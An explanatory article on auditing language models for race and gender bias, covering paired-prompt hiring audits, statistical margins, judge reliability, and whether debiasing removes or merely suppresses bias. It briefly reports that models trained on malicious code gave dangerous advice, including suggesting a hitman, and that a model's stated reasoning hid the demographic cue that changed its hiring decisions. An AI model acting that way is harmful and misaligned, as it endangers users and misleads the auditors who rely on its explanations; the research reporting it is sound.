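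A result of no difference can also be informative. If the pairs had split 55 to 55, the interval would have run from about −2 to +2 points, and the auditor could have reported that any average gap was probably no larger than 2 points. This is much more useful than "no bias found", which an auditor could also have reported after testing 30 applications.

If the employer has many positions, the auditor needs a stricter threshold. With 20 positions and no bias in any of them, the chance that at least one looks biased at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% here. The 70-to-40 result is no longer significant at that level, and with 110 split pairs the auditor would need 72 to 38. Gao and colleagues applied the same correction to their 14 models, which reduced the number that significantly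 favoured Black applicants from nine to seven.

A stricter threshold misses more real gaps. An auditor can recover some of them by using the first round as a screen and retesting the suspicious positions with fresh applications. The correction in the second round only has to cover those positions.

### A test on real teaching applications

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known audit of this kind, reported in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*. They obtained applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district through a public records request, and used the 801 that included a résumé and a recorded video interview. Each model received the job description, the résumé and a transcript of the interview. It summarized the candidate, rated their experience, professionalism and fit, then gave a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

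They began with the ordinary method, comparing selection rates among the real applicants. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), an early version of the study, reports inconclusive results. When only a score of 5 from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 counted as selection, the model selected women more often than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. When a 4 also counted, it selected white applicants more often, and men and women at nearly the same rate. When a 3 counted too, selection rates were nearly equal across all groups. The estimates were imprecise, and even precise ones could not have separated bias in the model from real differences between the applicants.

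The researchers made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white). They changed the name, title and pronouns, and replaced the applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities, chosen at random. They also removed details that might contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband. When they asked the models to state each invented applicant's race and gender, the answers mostly matched the intended identity.

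The published study covers 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. On average, the models rated women slightly higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates slightly higher than white ones. According to the supplemental material, these gaps amount to a few percentage points in hiring rates and are largest when only top ratings count.

The researchers then tested whether the result depended on the details of their setup. They reworded the prompt four times by translating it into another language and back. They also removed the written summary in one run and the interview transcripts in another, and added an instruction to follow federal guidance on discrimination. Because the Texas district is unusually diverse, they replaced its name with that of a mostly white district in West Virginia. The pattern persisted in every check, and a separate analysis found that the particular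 names chosen made little difference. This is good evidence that the finding isn't an accident of one prompt, though the researchers ran the prompt and context checks only on GPT-3.5.

The researchers suspect that the cause is the training that developers use to correct bias, but they didn't test this. *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, a summary from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, which funded the work, warns against treating the reversal as a "fairness fix".

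### Why other hiring audits found the opposite

Three of these audits include GPT-3.5, so comparing them helps show how far one result generalizes. The third, *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions.

| | GPT-3.5's task | What differed between versions | Gender favoured | Race favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
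| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate teaching applicants from 1 to 5 | Name, title, pronouns | Women | Black, Hispanic, Asian |
| Gao and colleagues | Say yes or no to a phone screen | Name | Men | White |
| Keita and colleagues | Estimate a salary | Name, title, pronouns, affiliations, descriptive words | Men | No consistent pattern across the five models |

In the Texas audit, GPT-3.5 already favoured women and minorities, which fits poorly with Gao and colleagues' account of a reversal between model generations. The version of GPT-3.5 may matter, since Gaebler and colleagues used one from January 2024, while Gao and colleagues date theirs to May 2023.

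The tasks also differed in almost every respect. Gao and colleagues gave the model a short structured profile for an entry-level job at a large company and required a one-word answer. Gaebler and colleagues gave the model a whole application and had it write about the candidate before rating them. Nobody has changed these features one at a time, so it's unclear which of them reversed the result.

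Keita and colleagues did test whether names or wording explained their result. All five models gave the male versions higher average salaries, by 1% to 2.8%, but those versions also contained words such as "decisive" where the female ones had words such as "empathetic". For 300 résumés, the researchers therefore put men's names on the "empathetic" versions and women's names on the "decisive" ones. They tested four models on these résumés, each in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior HR expert.

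The masculine wording raised the estimate in all eight cases, but the man's name, title and pronouns raised it in only four. In those four, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the original gap. Treating the headline figure as the effect of being called Ryan instead of Emily would therefore overstate that effect.

Audits that differ in other aspects of their design have also found different results. Karvonen and Marks (2025), as summarised by Keita and colleagues, found gaps of up to 12 points in interview rates in favour of Black and female candidates when they added realistic context to the prompts. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* reports discrimination, especially against Black men, in a simulation where language models retrieved résumés instead of rating them. The wording of the job advertisement may also matter. *Gender Bias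 in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes work by Sivakaminathan and Musi in which ChatGPT's evaluations reproduced the gendered framing of adverts in male-dominated fields.

Outside hiring, Bowen, Price and colleagues changed the applicant's race on real mortgage applications. Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* reports that the models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical applicants. This is the opposite of what a bank would have expected from the Texas audit.

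These conflicts seriously weaken any claim that language models in general favour one group, but they weaken the individual audits much less, because an employer screening teachers with one of these models needs to know what happens in that task. Gaebler and colleagues draw the same conclusion and call for a separate audit of each application.

### Extending the method to chat

OpenAI's study of user names, by Eloundou and colleagues, was an early attempt to use paired prompts where the replies contain no yes-or-no answer to count. GPT-4o judged the pairs of replies, and the main difficulty was telling a stereotype from ordinary variation.

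Suppose users ask for project ideas, and ChatGPT suggests teaching projects half the time and engineering projects half the time, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of pairs, Mary will get teaching and John engineering, which looks like a stereotype. In another quarter, they will get the reverse. OpenAI's measure subtracts the second rate from the first, so here it is zero. If Mary got teaching 60% of the time and John 40%, the stereotyped pairs would make up 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% and the reversed ones 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. The net rate would be 20%, which equals the difference between 60% and 40%, the same subtraction as 70 minus 40 in the résumé audit.

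The published rates, such as the one above 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo's stories, are net rates of this kind. The researchers found no significant differences in the quality of the replies. Stereotype rates were about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory feature as when it came from the user's written instructions. An auditor who tested only names given in the instructions would have underestimated the problem in the deployed system.

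The audit's findings depend on how well GPT-4o judges the replies. At first, when the researchers told it which reply had gone to which group, it labelled nearly every difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again when they swapped the labels. They fixed this by hiding which group had received each reply and having GPT-4o identify which reply would be stereotypical for each group. They then compared its ratings with human ratings, using 50 pairs of replies for gender and similar studies for race.

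| Comparison | Correlation with human ratings | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and white | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and white | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and white | 0.34 | 42% |

The last column is a harsh test because many ratings were close to zero, so their direction means little. The gender results are fairly trustworthy. The low rates of Hispanic stereotypes could mean that ChatGPT rarely produces them or that GPT-4o rarely recognises them.

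OpenAI was still reporting a test of this name in 2026, and researchers elsewhere have applied paired prompts to narrower kinds of text. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) swaps 320 first names to test résumé summaries. Keita and colleagues had models write short recommendations, and the ones for women contained more adjectives about warmth and fewer about assertiveness. Much of that difference disappeared when the researchers removed the words they had put into the résumés, since a model that merely repeats its input will seem biased if the inputs differ.

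In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, three researchers at the vendor Observe.AI tested 18 models on 3,000 real call transcripts. The models answered questions such as whether the worker had acknowledged the customer's concern. Changes that should have been irrelevant, from the worker's name to their level of formality, reversed between 5.4% and 13.0% of verdicts, depending on the model. This flip rate measures how unstable the verdicts are, but it counts reversals in both directions. The résumé audit's flip rate would be 11%, and would be the same if the reversed pairs had split 55 to 55. To find out which group is disadvantaged, an auditor also needs to subtract the reversals in one direction from those in the other.

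### Verdicts within a declared scope

*Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for turning an interval into a conclusion. Before testing, the auditor declares the prompt, the settings, the feature to measure, the target and the largest acceptable gap. If the whole interval lies within that limit, the audit supports the claim of fairness. If the whole interval lies above it, the audit finds a violation. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

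The researchers applied the rule to Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image generator, both on its own and with StayFair, a method intended to make it fairer. The feature was how masculine the person in the picture looked, which a separate model scored from 0 to 1. The target average was 0.5, with a tolerance of 0.10. They looked for the worst gap across eight settings of the guidance scale.

| Prompt | Standard model | With StayFair |
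|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 0.37 to 0.47: violated | 0.16 to 0.26: violated |
| Librarian | 0.41 to 0.51: violated | 0.34 to 0.44: violated |
| Scientist | 0.07 to 0.17: inconclusive | 0.04 to 0.14: inconclusive |

StayFair roughly halved the gap for lawyers and still failed, and no prompt passed. The margin of error is

√(ln(2K/α)/(2N)),

where K is the number of settings, N the number of samples at each, and α the accepted chance of error. With 8 settings, 1,000 samples and α = 0.10, it is 0.05. Because K is in the formula, the margin already allows for having searched for the worst setting. For StayFair's scientists, the measured gap was about 0.09. If it stayed there, the auditor would need a margin below 0.01 to declare the claim supported, which would take about 35,000 samples per setting.

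Generating and scoring that many images at 5 seconds each would take about 16 days of computing. Rahman and colleagues avoid this by training a small model to imitate how the masculinity score changes as the generator produces an image. The small model produces a sample in 0.26 seconds, 19.4 times as fast, not counting the time spent on the real images needed to train it.

The verdicts in the table come from this imitation, and the intervals cover only its sampling error. When the researchers compared its scores with those of real images, the two distributions differed by 0.01 to 0.09, depending on the prompt and setting. For scientists, the difference was at least 0.04 at every setting. An error that large wouldn't change the verdict on lawyers, but it could easily change a close one. Drawing more samples from the imitation wouldn't reduce the error.

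The same rule works for hiring. The worked résumé audit, with its interval of 1.0 to 5.0 points, would support a claim of fairness at a tolerance of 6 points, show a violation at half a point, and be inconclusive at 3. Gao and colleagues' sample was large enough for sharper conclusions. No model released since 2024 had more than 3,643 split pairs out of 24,024, which puts the margin of error at half a point or less. At a tolerance of one point, Llama 3.1 8B would be in violation, with a gap of 3.0 points in favour of Black applicants, while GPT-5.4 mini's race gap of 0.14 points would support a claim of fairness on race for that task. That result is about as close to a certificate of fairness as the method gets, and it covers one prompt, one set of entry-level jobs and one list of names.

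### What names carry, and what they miss

Names signal race and sex, but Keita and colleagues cite evidence that they also signal education, income and citizenship. A model that marks down a typically Black name may therefore be reacting to an association with poverty. This distinction matters little to the applicant, who loses the interview either way, but it matters to a developer looking for the cause. The result also may not hold for Black applicants with names like Emily, which aren't typically Black. Using many names reduces the influence of any one name, but not of an association they all share. Adding other cues, such as membership of a society for Black engineers, makes the intended group clearer but also adds information an employer might reasonably value.

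A bigger weakness of name tests is that they can miss disparities caused by other information in an application. If the software strips names before the model reads an application, swapping names will show no effect. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs from the real applications and found that each group's selection rate barely changed. A simple statistical model could still predict race and gender accurately from what was left. An auditor therefore needs paired prompts to isolate the effect of the cue, and selection rates among real applicants to catch disparities with other causes.

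No scoped audit covers a use that nobody listed. OpenAI's 66 tasks left out most of its prompts. The company's rules at the time of the study prohibited some high-stakes automated decisions, but people may have made them anyway. Testing a random sample of all traffic helps with common uses that the auditor overlooked but does little for rare ones. A use that makes up one prompt in 10,000 would appear about ten times in the random sample of 100,000 that OpenAI set aside, too few to reveal anything but an extreme bias. This is a small problem for an employer with one tool, since it can find out what its staff use the tool for. It is more serious for the provider of a general-purpose model, which should state which uses its audit leaves out.

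### Can AI pay for the extra audits?

The work grows with every use, attribute and model an audit covers. The Texas audit needed about 70,000 ratings for one job, and Keita and colleagues planned 1.49 million requests for one simulated hiring process. Language models can do most of this work, and they did in these studies. GPT-4o both sorted OpenAI's chats by task and judged them, GPT-4 reworded the Texas prompts, and Claude checked that the altered call transcripts kept their meaning.

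How far to trust such help depends on the task. Turning free-form answers into a table of ratings seems safe. Gaebler and colleagues used GPT-4o mini for this and found no errors in the 100 responses they checked by hand, which makes an error rate above about 3% unlikely. But a quarter of the answers from one model, Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, contained no usable rating, and this happened 6.3 percentage points more often for Asian applicants than for white ones. An automated audit that dropped those answers without reporting it could have shown a false gap between groups or hidden a real one.

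Judging harm is much less reliable, as the ratings of Hispanic stereotypes show. GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.34 with those of human raters. Using a different model as the judge may help. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B reached 0.69 on the same comparison, though it was no better than GPT-4o on gender or the other racial groups. These figures are rough because they are based on about 50 pairs, and GPT-4o's true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.6.

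The auditor also has to check the judge again for each new use, because recognising a stereotype in a story is different from recognising one in medical advice. With 50 human-rated pairs for each of four comparisons, one use would require 200 pairs, which a school district could manage for its own audit. Covering 66 tasks would require 13,200 pairs, which a large AI company could afford.

With AI assistance, running an audit takes little work, but people still have to choose which harm to measure, how much of it to tolerate and which realistic cases to test. A provider could have an AI judge screen every task and use human raters only for tasks where the stakes are high or the judge performs poorly.

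## Can bias be removed from a language model?

People often use "removing bias" to describe three different results. Removing a bias, strictly speaking, means that nothing in the model produces it any more, so no prompt can bring it out. Suppressing a bias means that the model still contains a harmful association but rarely shows it in the situations its developers trained or tested. Reducing a bias in one use means that a measured gap, such as a difference in interview rates, falls to a level someone has declared acceptable. An employer screening applicants needs only the third result. The arguments that mitigation is impossible are strongest against removal.

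### Why bias might be built in

*Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2025) presents the fullest argument of this kind. This position paper bases its argument on how developers build these models and reports no new experiments.

The argument starts from the goal of pretraining, which is to match the probabilities of human text as closely as possible. Developers measure the mismatch with cross-entropy, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Suppose that, at some point in sentences about nurses, the next word is "she" 90% of the time and "he" 10% of the time. A model that matches those probabilities has a cross-entropy of 0.33, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives each word 50%. Training therefore pushes the model towards the 90/10 split, just as it teaches the model to expect "nurse" near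 "hospital" more often than near "theatre".

Deleting the biased sentences would not be enough, because models also learn indirect connections. In Resnik's example, writers rarely mention *Les Misérables* and the battle of Thermopylae together, but a model can connect them because both often occur near the word "outnumbered". It could similarly connect nurses with women through a chain of other words. He concludes that a model good enough to predict human text must capture much of what shaped that text in people's minds, including both grammar and stereotypes.

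Three facts about nurses, all of them statistically true, show why he thinks training cannot sort the harmful patterns from the rest.

| Fact | Why it is true | Is it acceptable to use it to guess who is a nurse? |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses work in healthcare | It is part of the word's meaning | Yes |
| Nurses often wear blue at work | It happens to be true today | Yes |
| Nurses often wear dresses to formal events | It happens to be true today | Often not |

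Most people would object if a party guest met a couple, one in a suit and one in a dress, and guessed from the clothes that the woman was the nurse, although the statistics favour that guess. Cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models, doesn't measure meaning or acceptability. It rewards a model for learning any pattern that improves its predictions. Developers could not solve the problem by training a model to ignore patterns in general, because, as the review *AI biases as asymmetries* points out, language models rely on uneven patterns in their data to work at all.

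### Human feedback and its penalty

Resnik doubts that training on human feedback can solve the problem. The people who give the feedback are few and follow the developers' instructions, so their biases partly replace those of the far larger number of people who wrote the training text. Norms also change, and he notes that wearing glasses carried a stigma in the 1930s that seems absurd now.

His most technical objection concerns a penalty in the training method. If developers trained only for high ratings, the model could drift into gibberish that happened to score well. They therefore train the new model to maximise

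average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ original model).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original's, and β sets the size of the penalty. He concludes that developers who push too hard against harmful patterns risk damaging the useful ones they spent so much to acquire.

The mathematics supports a narrower conclusion. For any two replies to the same prompt, the ideal solution to this trade-off satisfies

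new odds = original odds × e^(difference in reward ÷ β).

Suppose the original model makes the nurse in a story a woman nine times out of ten, so the odds are 9 to 1. If both versions of the story earn the same reward, the multiplier is e⁰, or 1, and the odds stay at 9 to 1 however long the training lasts. To make the odds even, the version with a male nurse would have to earn about 2.2β more, since ln 9 is about 2.2. The formula allows this, but human judges have little reason to give the extra reward, because a single story about a female nurse has nothing wrong with it and the stereotype appears only across many stories.

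So the penalty mainly preserves biases that the judges don't notice. The large drop in measured stereotypes in OpenAI's ChatGPT study suggests that this kind of training can greatly reduce bias when developers reward the right behaviour.

Resnik also worries about side effects, since nobody can see clearly what such training changes inside a model. He cites Betley and colleagues, who trained models to write malicious code and found that they then gave dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. One suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. Resnik compares mitigation to squeezing a balloon, which bulges somewhere else. The code experiment shows that the effects of training can spread in unexpected ways, but it doesn't show that a bias reduced in one place has to reappear in another.

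### Objections and replies

The article ends with objections from reviewers and colleagues, one of whom asked for evidence that these biases harm anyone. Resnik had trouble finding any systematic study of real-world harm, because researchers had nearly always measured bias in artificial tests. He replies that signs of harm in a laboratory are enough to delay a new drug, and that American shops won't sell a toaster oven without a safety label. This is a good argument for caution, but it doesn't address whether bias can be removed.

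A more damaging objection is that models might learn from text itself which patterns are stereotypes. People write a great deal about sexism, employment law and the rudeness of assuming that a woman at a party is a nurse, and a model has to predict that text too. He concedes that he has no proof that models don't learn this, but he thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who claims they do. He won't accept a model's answers as evidence, because a model can answer well and still contain the bias.

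That condition makes his claim very hard to test. When asked what evidence would change his mind, he replied that testing alone should not settle the question without an understanding of the mechanism. He is right that testing can reveal a bias but can't prove that none is left. However, much of the evidence he cites for hidden bias also comes from testing how models behave.

Some people object that humans are biased too. He answers that society has long experience of human prejudice and some ways of countering it, but very little experience of what to expect from a model. Engineers can also change a model's design. He would like future models to keep a word's stable meaning separate from people's associations with it, so that a rule could forbid certain inferences from using those associations. He does not offer a design and accepts that such models might be less useful for a while.

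He also accepts that his conclusion depends on current practice, in which developers train general-purpose models on huge, largely unselected collections of text. More careful selection might produce less biased models, but they might not stay that way. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that models can develop new biases as they try out options.

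### Associations and decisions

Even if every model contains harmful associations, they need not produce harmful decisions. Resnik's own definition of harmful bias concerns outputs. He compares a system's probabilities for each output with the probabilities it would have without information it ought to ignore, such as an applicant's sex. If the two sets of probabilities match, the applicant's sex made no difference. (The printed formula takes the reciprocal of the difference, which would make the bias infinite in exactly this case. This is presumably a slip.)

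By that definition, a hiring system could contain every stereotype about nurses and still be unbiased if none of them affected whom it selected. He accepts that developers can get a model to respond in less biased, "or perhaps even unbiased", ways when they prompt it directly, but he worries that the association remains in the model and that another prompt could bring it out.

Removing bias completely would also make a model worse at recognising stereotypes. Wang and colleagues point out that a model has to know that people associate women with shopping in order to recognise that stereotype. The same association is harmful when it influences a loan decision, and this is one of the conflicts between uses that make a single fair model so hard to build. The practical question is therefore how often hidden associations affect what models do.

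### What debiasing left in word vectors

The classic demonstration that bias can be hidden involves word vectors, an older technology. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words used in similar contexts have similar numbers. Bolukbasi and colleagues defined a word's gender bias as its position along the line from "she" to "he", and removed the bias by setting that position to zero for every word that should be neutral. Zhao and colleagues instead trained new vectors that concentrated information about gender in one number, which users could leave out.

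Both methods worked well by that definition. But Gonen and Goldberg pointed out in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) that most words kept the same neighbours. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

They tested how much gender information remained. They took the 500 words with the strongest original lean towards women and the 500 with the strongest lean towards men, and had a program sort them into two clusters without telling it anything about gender. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words and asked it to predict the original lean of 4,000 others. Guessing would be right half the time.

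| | Clusters match gender | Classifier is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Bolukbasi's vectors, before | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Bolukbasi's vectors, after | 92.5% | 88.9% |
| Zhao's method, ordinary vectors | 100% | 98.7% |
| Zhao's method, debiased vectors | 85.6% | 96.5% |

A mitigation can therefore reduce the developers' chosen measure of bias to almost nothing while leaving most of the pattern in place. The percentages overstate the problem, because the supposedly neutral words included "breastfeeding" and "mums", so some of the recovered information was part of the words' ordinary meaning. Gonen and Goldberg argued, plausibly, that a résumé classifier would have plenty of opportunity to use what remained, but they didn't test any decisions or measure how often a classifier would do so.

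### Prejudice against a dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested hypothetical decisions in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They gave models short texts in African American English or standardised American English, without mentioning race, and measured the probabilities the models assigned to different adjectives, jobs and verdicts for the writer. Part of the study used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation that kept the meaning. In one pair, the writer describes waking from a bad dream with "I be so happy" in the original and "I am so happy" in the translation.

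The study tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. When GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were asked directly about African Americans, the adjectives they associated most strongly with the group were all positive, such as "brilliant". For people who wrote in African American English, the strongest associations were all negative, such as "lazy". The models also matched these writers with less prestigious jobs.

In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of the others. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of defendants who used African American English and 22.8% of the others. No court would decide a case this way, so the percentages are weak evidence about real sentencing. The researchers found that neither a general bias against dialects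 nor a bias against non-standard spelling and grammar could explain the gap between the two groups.

Larger models showed less open prejudice but more prejudice against the dialect. To see what human feedback changed, the researchers compared GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained without it, with GPT-3.5. They scored the adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| Average score of adjectives | GPT-3, no human feedback | GPT-3.5, human feedback |
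|---|---|---|
| Asked about African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Shown African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Hofmann and colleagues say that human feedback widened the discrepancy between open and hidden stereotypes. The discrepancy grew from about 1.4 points to 2.1, but only because the open stereotypes improved. The hidden ones showed no measurable change, although with nine prompts per model the comparison could have missed a moderate one.

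This is a clear case of suppression, but it is weaker evidence that the bias can't be removed, because nobody had tried to remove it. The researchers note that common datasets for human feedback contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. Under the training formula, a pattern that never affects the reward keeps its original odds, so the bias would be expected to persist without such examples. Adding them is an obvious experiment. The newest model in the study was a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, so the figures may not describe the models people use now.

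### Word associations, and a retest

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted a well-known psychological test. The human version measures how quickly people pair words, on the theory that quick pairings reveal associations they might not admit to. Models have no comparable reaction time, so the researchers gave each model a list of words and asked it to write one of two names or groups after each. They scored the result as

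share of one set given to the stereotyped group + share of the other set given to the other group − 1.

If a model gives all the wedding words to Julia and all the office words to Ben, the score is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. An even split scores 0, and a complete reversal of the stereotype scores −1. In one test of science and humanities subjects, GPT-4 gave five of seven humanities to "girl" and five of seven sciences to "boy", for a score of 0.43.

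GPT-4 looked almost perfect on standard tests, for example answering 98% of BBQ's ambiguous questions correctly. But the word test found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes across eight models.

The researchers also tested decisions that matched the word lists. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of two people and then assigned each a task, such as leading a workshop on weddings or one on management. The eight models again showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes. Word scores predicted GPT-4's decisions, with the odds of a stereotyped decision rising 2.7 times for each one-point increase in the score. GPT-4 had just paired the same words in the same prompt, which makes this link weaker evidence than it seems. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the close match limits how far the result applies to real decisions.

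The form of the question also mattered. GPT-4's decisions were less biased, though still not perfectly fair, when each question was about one person and called for a yes or no answer. It approved of women studying science 91% of the time and humanities 100% of the time. Many hiring tools assess applicants individually, so a test that forces a choice between two people may overstate their bias. Such a test would be more relevant to a manager who asks a chatbot which of two employees to promote.

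Human-feedback training may contribute to the problem. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found that it can increase bias on such word tests. When a word was ambiguous, as "black" often is, models trained this way failed to represent race in the early stages of processing. The researchers think this probably kept the safeguards against racist output from activating.

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the word test on newer models, using the 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias. It ran each test 50 times with and without reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

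| Average bias score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning cut the score by about two thirds for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and barely changed it for Google's and Meta's. The result for Anthropic's Claude is the most informative because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model, whereas for OpenAI they had to compare two different models.

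A second experiment bears directly on the nurse argument. It tested neutral words that pick up positive or negative associations from the words they usually appear with. People usually "cause" damage and "restore" peace, for example, so "cause" has negative associations and "restore" has positive ones. Apsel and Jones found that reasoning did not reduce these harmless associations in any of the models. So at least some models, when they reason, treat racial and sexual stereotypes differently from other patterns in language. Resnik could reply that the difference comes from later training and not from the text, or that the models have only learned to answer this kind of test well. Apsel and Jones raise the second possibility themselves.

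All these models date from 2025 or earlier, but stereotypes have not disappeared since. LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d’IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (August 2026) reported on a study by Giskard, an AI-security company. Giskard tested 23 models, including some from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, in ten languages and found harmful associations in every model.

### Prompts against changes inside the model

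The best evidence on how to reduce bias in one particular use of a model comes from hiring. Earlier researchers found that a simple instruction, such as a reminder that discrimination is illegal, nearly eliminated race and gender gaps in models' decisions. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether such instructions still worked when the task was more like real recruitment.

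The researchers used résumés from the information technology sector and changed the names to signal race and gender. Each model screened the résumés under four anti-bias instructions. In the simple version of the task, the gaps by race and gender were close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, and in some tests told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

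The gaps in interview rates came back. For Mistral Small, the racial gap rose from 2 percentage points to 11. Whenever the added context produced a bias, it favoured Black over white applicants and women over men. The researchers suspected that phrases about diversity on Meta's careers page might be responsible, but deleting those phrases left the gap about the same.

Asking the models to reason before answering helped only sometimes. It removed the racial gap in three leading commercial models when the prompt included Meta's description, but a gap returned when the prompt also included the instruction to be highly selective. In one test of Claude 4 Sonnet's built-in reasoning, Black and female applicants still had interview rates 10 to 11 points higher. Changing the demographic cue reversed the decision on 63 résumés, but the written reasoning never mentioned race or gender in those cases.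 So lower scores on a word test don't guarantee fair decisions, and an auditor can't rely on a model's explanations to find the bias.

Karvonen and Marks then changed the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on invented examples that differ by race or gender, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other and rescale the result. This gives a direction, u, along which the model's activations tend to differ between the groups.
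3. Find the midpoint, b, between the two groups' average positions along that direction.
4. Whenever the model processes a résumé, move its activations to the midpoint.

If v is the original list of activations, the corrected list is

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u,

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along the direction u. Suppose the average position is 6 for typically white names and 2 for typically Black names. The midpoint is 4. A résumé at 5.5 moves back by 1.5, one at 2.5 moves forward by 1.5, and both end up at 4. Everything the model represents in other directions stays the same. The software repeats this at every layer and for every token.

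In the four downloadable models they tested, this cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting and usually below 1 point. It also worked when they removed the names and signalled race through a college, such as the historically Black Morehouse College or the mostly white Emory University. The researchers had derived the directions from other examples, so the correction did not simply depend on a memorised list of names.

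The method's side effects were mostly small. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma 2 and 1.1 for the larger Gemma 3 model, but by 3.7 for the smaller one. A cruder version, which set the position to zero instead of the midpoint, badly damaged both Gemma 3 models. Where there was no bias to correct, the method changed overall acceptance rates by at most 1.8 points.

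Gonen and Goldberg's criticism of word vectors probably applies here too, since this method also neutralises a direction and could leave information about race elsewhere in the model. But Karvonen and Marks measured interview decisions, and those became much more equal. They do not claim to have erased the model's concepts of race and gender, and they say it may still associate nurses with caregiving. An employer could apply the correction only when the model reads résumés, which avoids the damage that a permanent change might do to other uses.

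The method requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model depends on the provider. The study covered only Black and white applicants, and only men and women, and most of its prompts lacked the detailed job descriptions that real recruiters use. Sun and colleagues' results also suggest that making a model less aware of race could backfire on tasks where its safeguards depend on recognising race.

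Good results on simple hiring tests should also be treated with caution, including the near-zero racial gap that Gao and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4 mini. Karvonen and Marks also saw small gaps in their simple test until they added the company description.

### When equal treatment is the mistake

The hiring gaps are harder to explain if models merely reproduce the prejudices in their training text, since those would more naturally favour white men. Developers may have overcorrected in later training, but none of these studies shows that this is the cause.

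A better-known case of overcorrection came in 2024, when Google's Gemini generated pictures of racially diverse Nazis. Adding variety is a reasonable fix for an image generator that draws nearly every doctor as a white man, but it makes pictures of German soldiers from the 1940s historically inaccurate. A developer who measured only the variety of the people in the pictures would have counted both changes as improvements.

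Wang and colleagues argue that much fairness research encourages this mistake. They reviewed 37 benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded treating all groups the same. One of their own questions concerns a synagogue hiring an executive director. American law allows the synagogue to consider only Jewish candidates, though it bars most employers from considering religion at all.

They use two scores. Difference awareness is the share of questions with a real difference that the model answers correctly. Contextual awareness takes all the correct distinctions and divides them by that number plus the distinctions the model drew when it should have treated the groups alike. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions of each kind, and a developer then adds an instruction to avoid bias:

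| | Before the instruction | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct distinctions, out of 1,000 | 600 | 300 |
| False distinctions, out of 1,000 | 150 | 50 |
| Difference awareness | 60% | 30% |
| Contextual awareness | 600 ÷ 750 = 80% | 300 ÷ 350 = 86% |

The instruction reduces false distinctions from 150 to 50, but it also removes half of the model's correct distinctions. A conventional benchmark would record only the fall in false distinctions, so the instruction would look like a success.

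The numbers in the table are invented, but Wang and colleagues found the same kind of loss when they tried four published anti-bias prompts on three of their larger models. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. The main exception was a set of questions about which religious groups could seek asylum. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation now answered that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to recognise differences raised difference awareness but also produced more false distinctions. More capable models did better on contextual awareness but no better on difference awareness.

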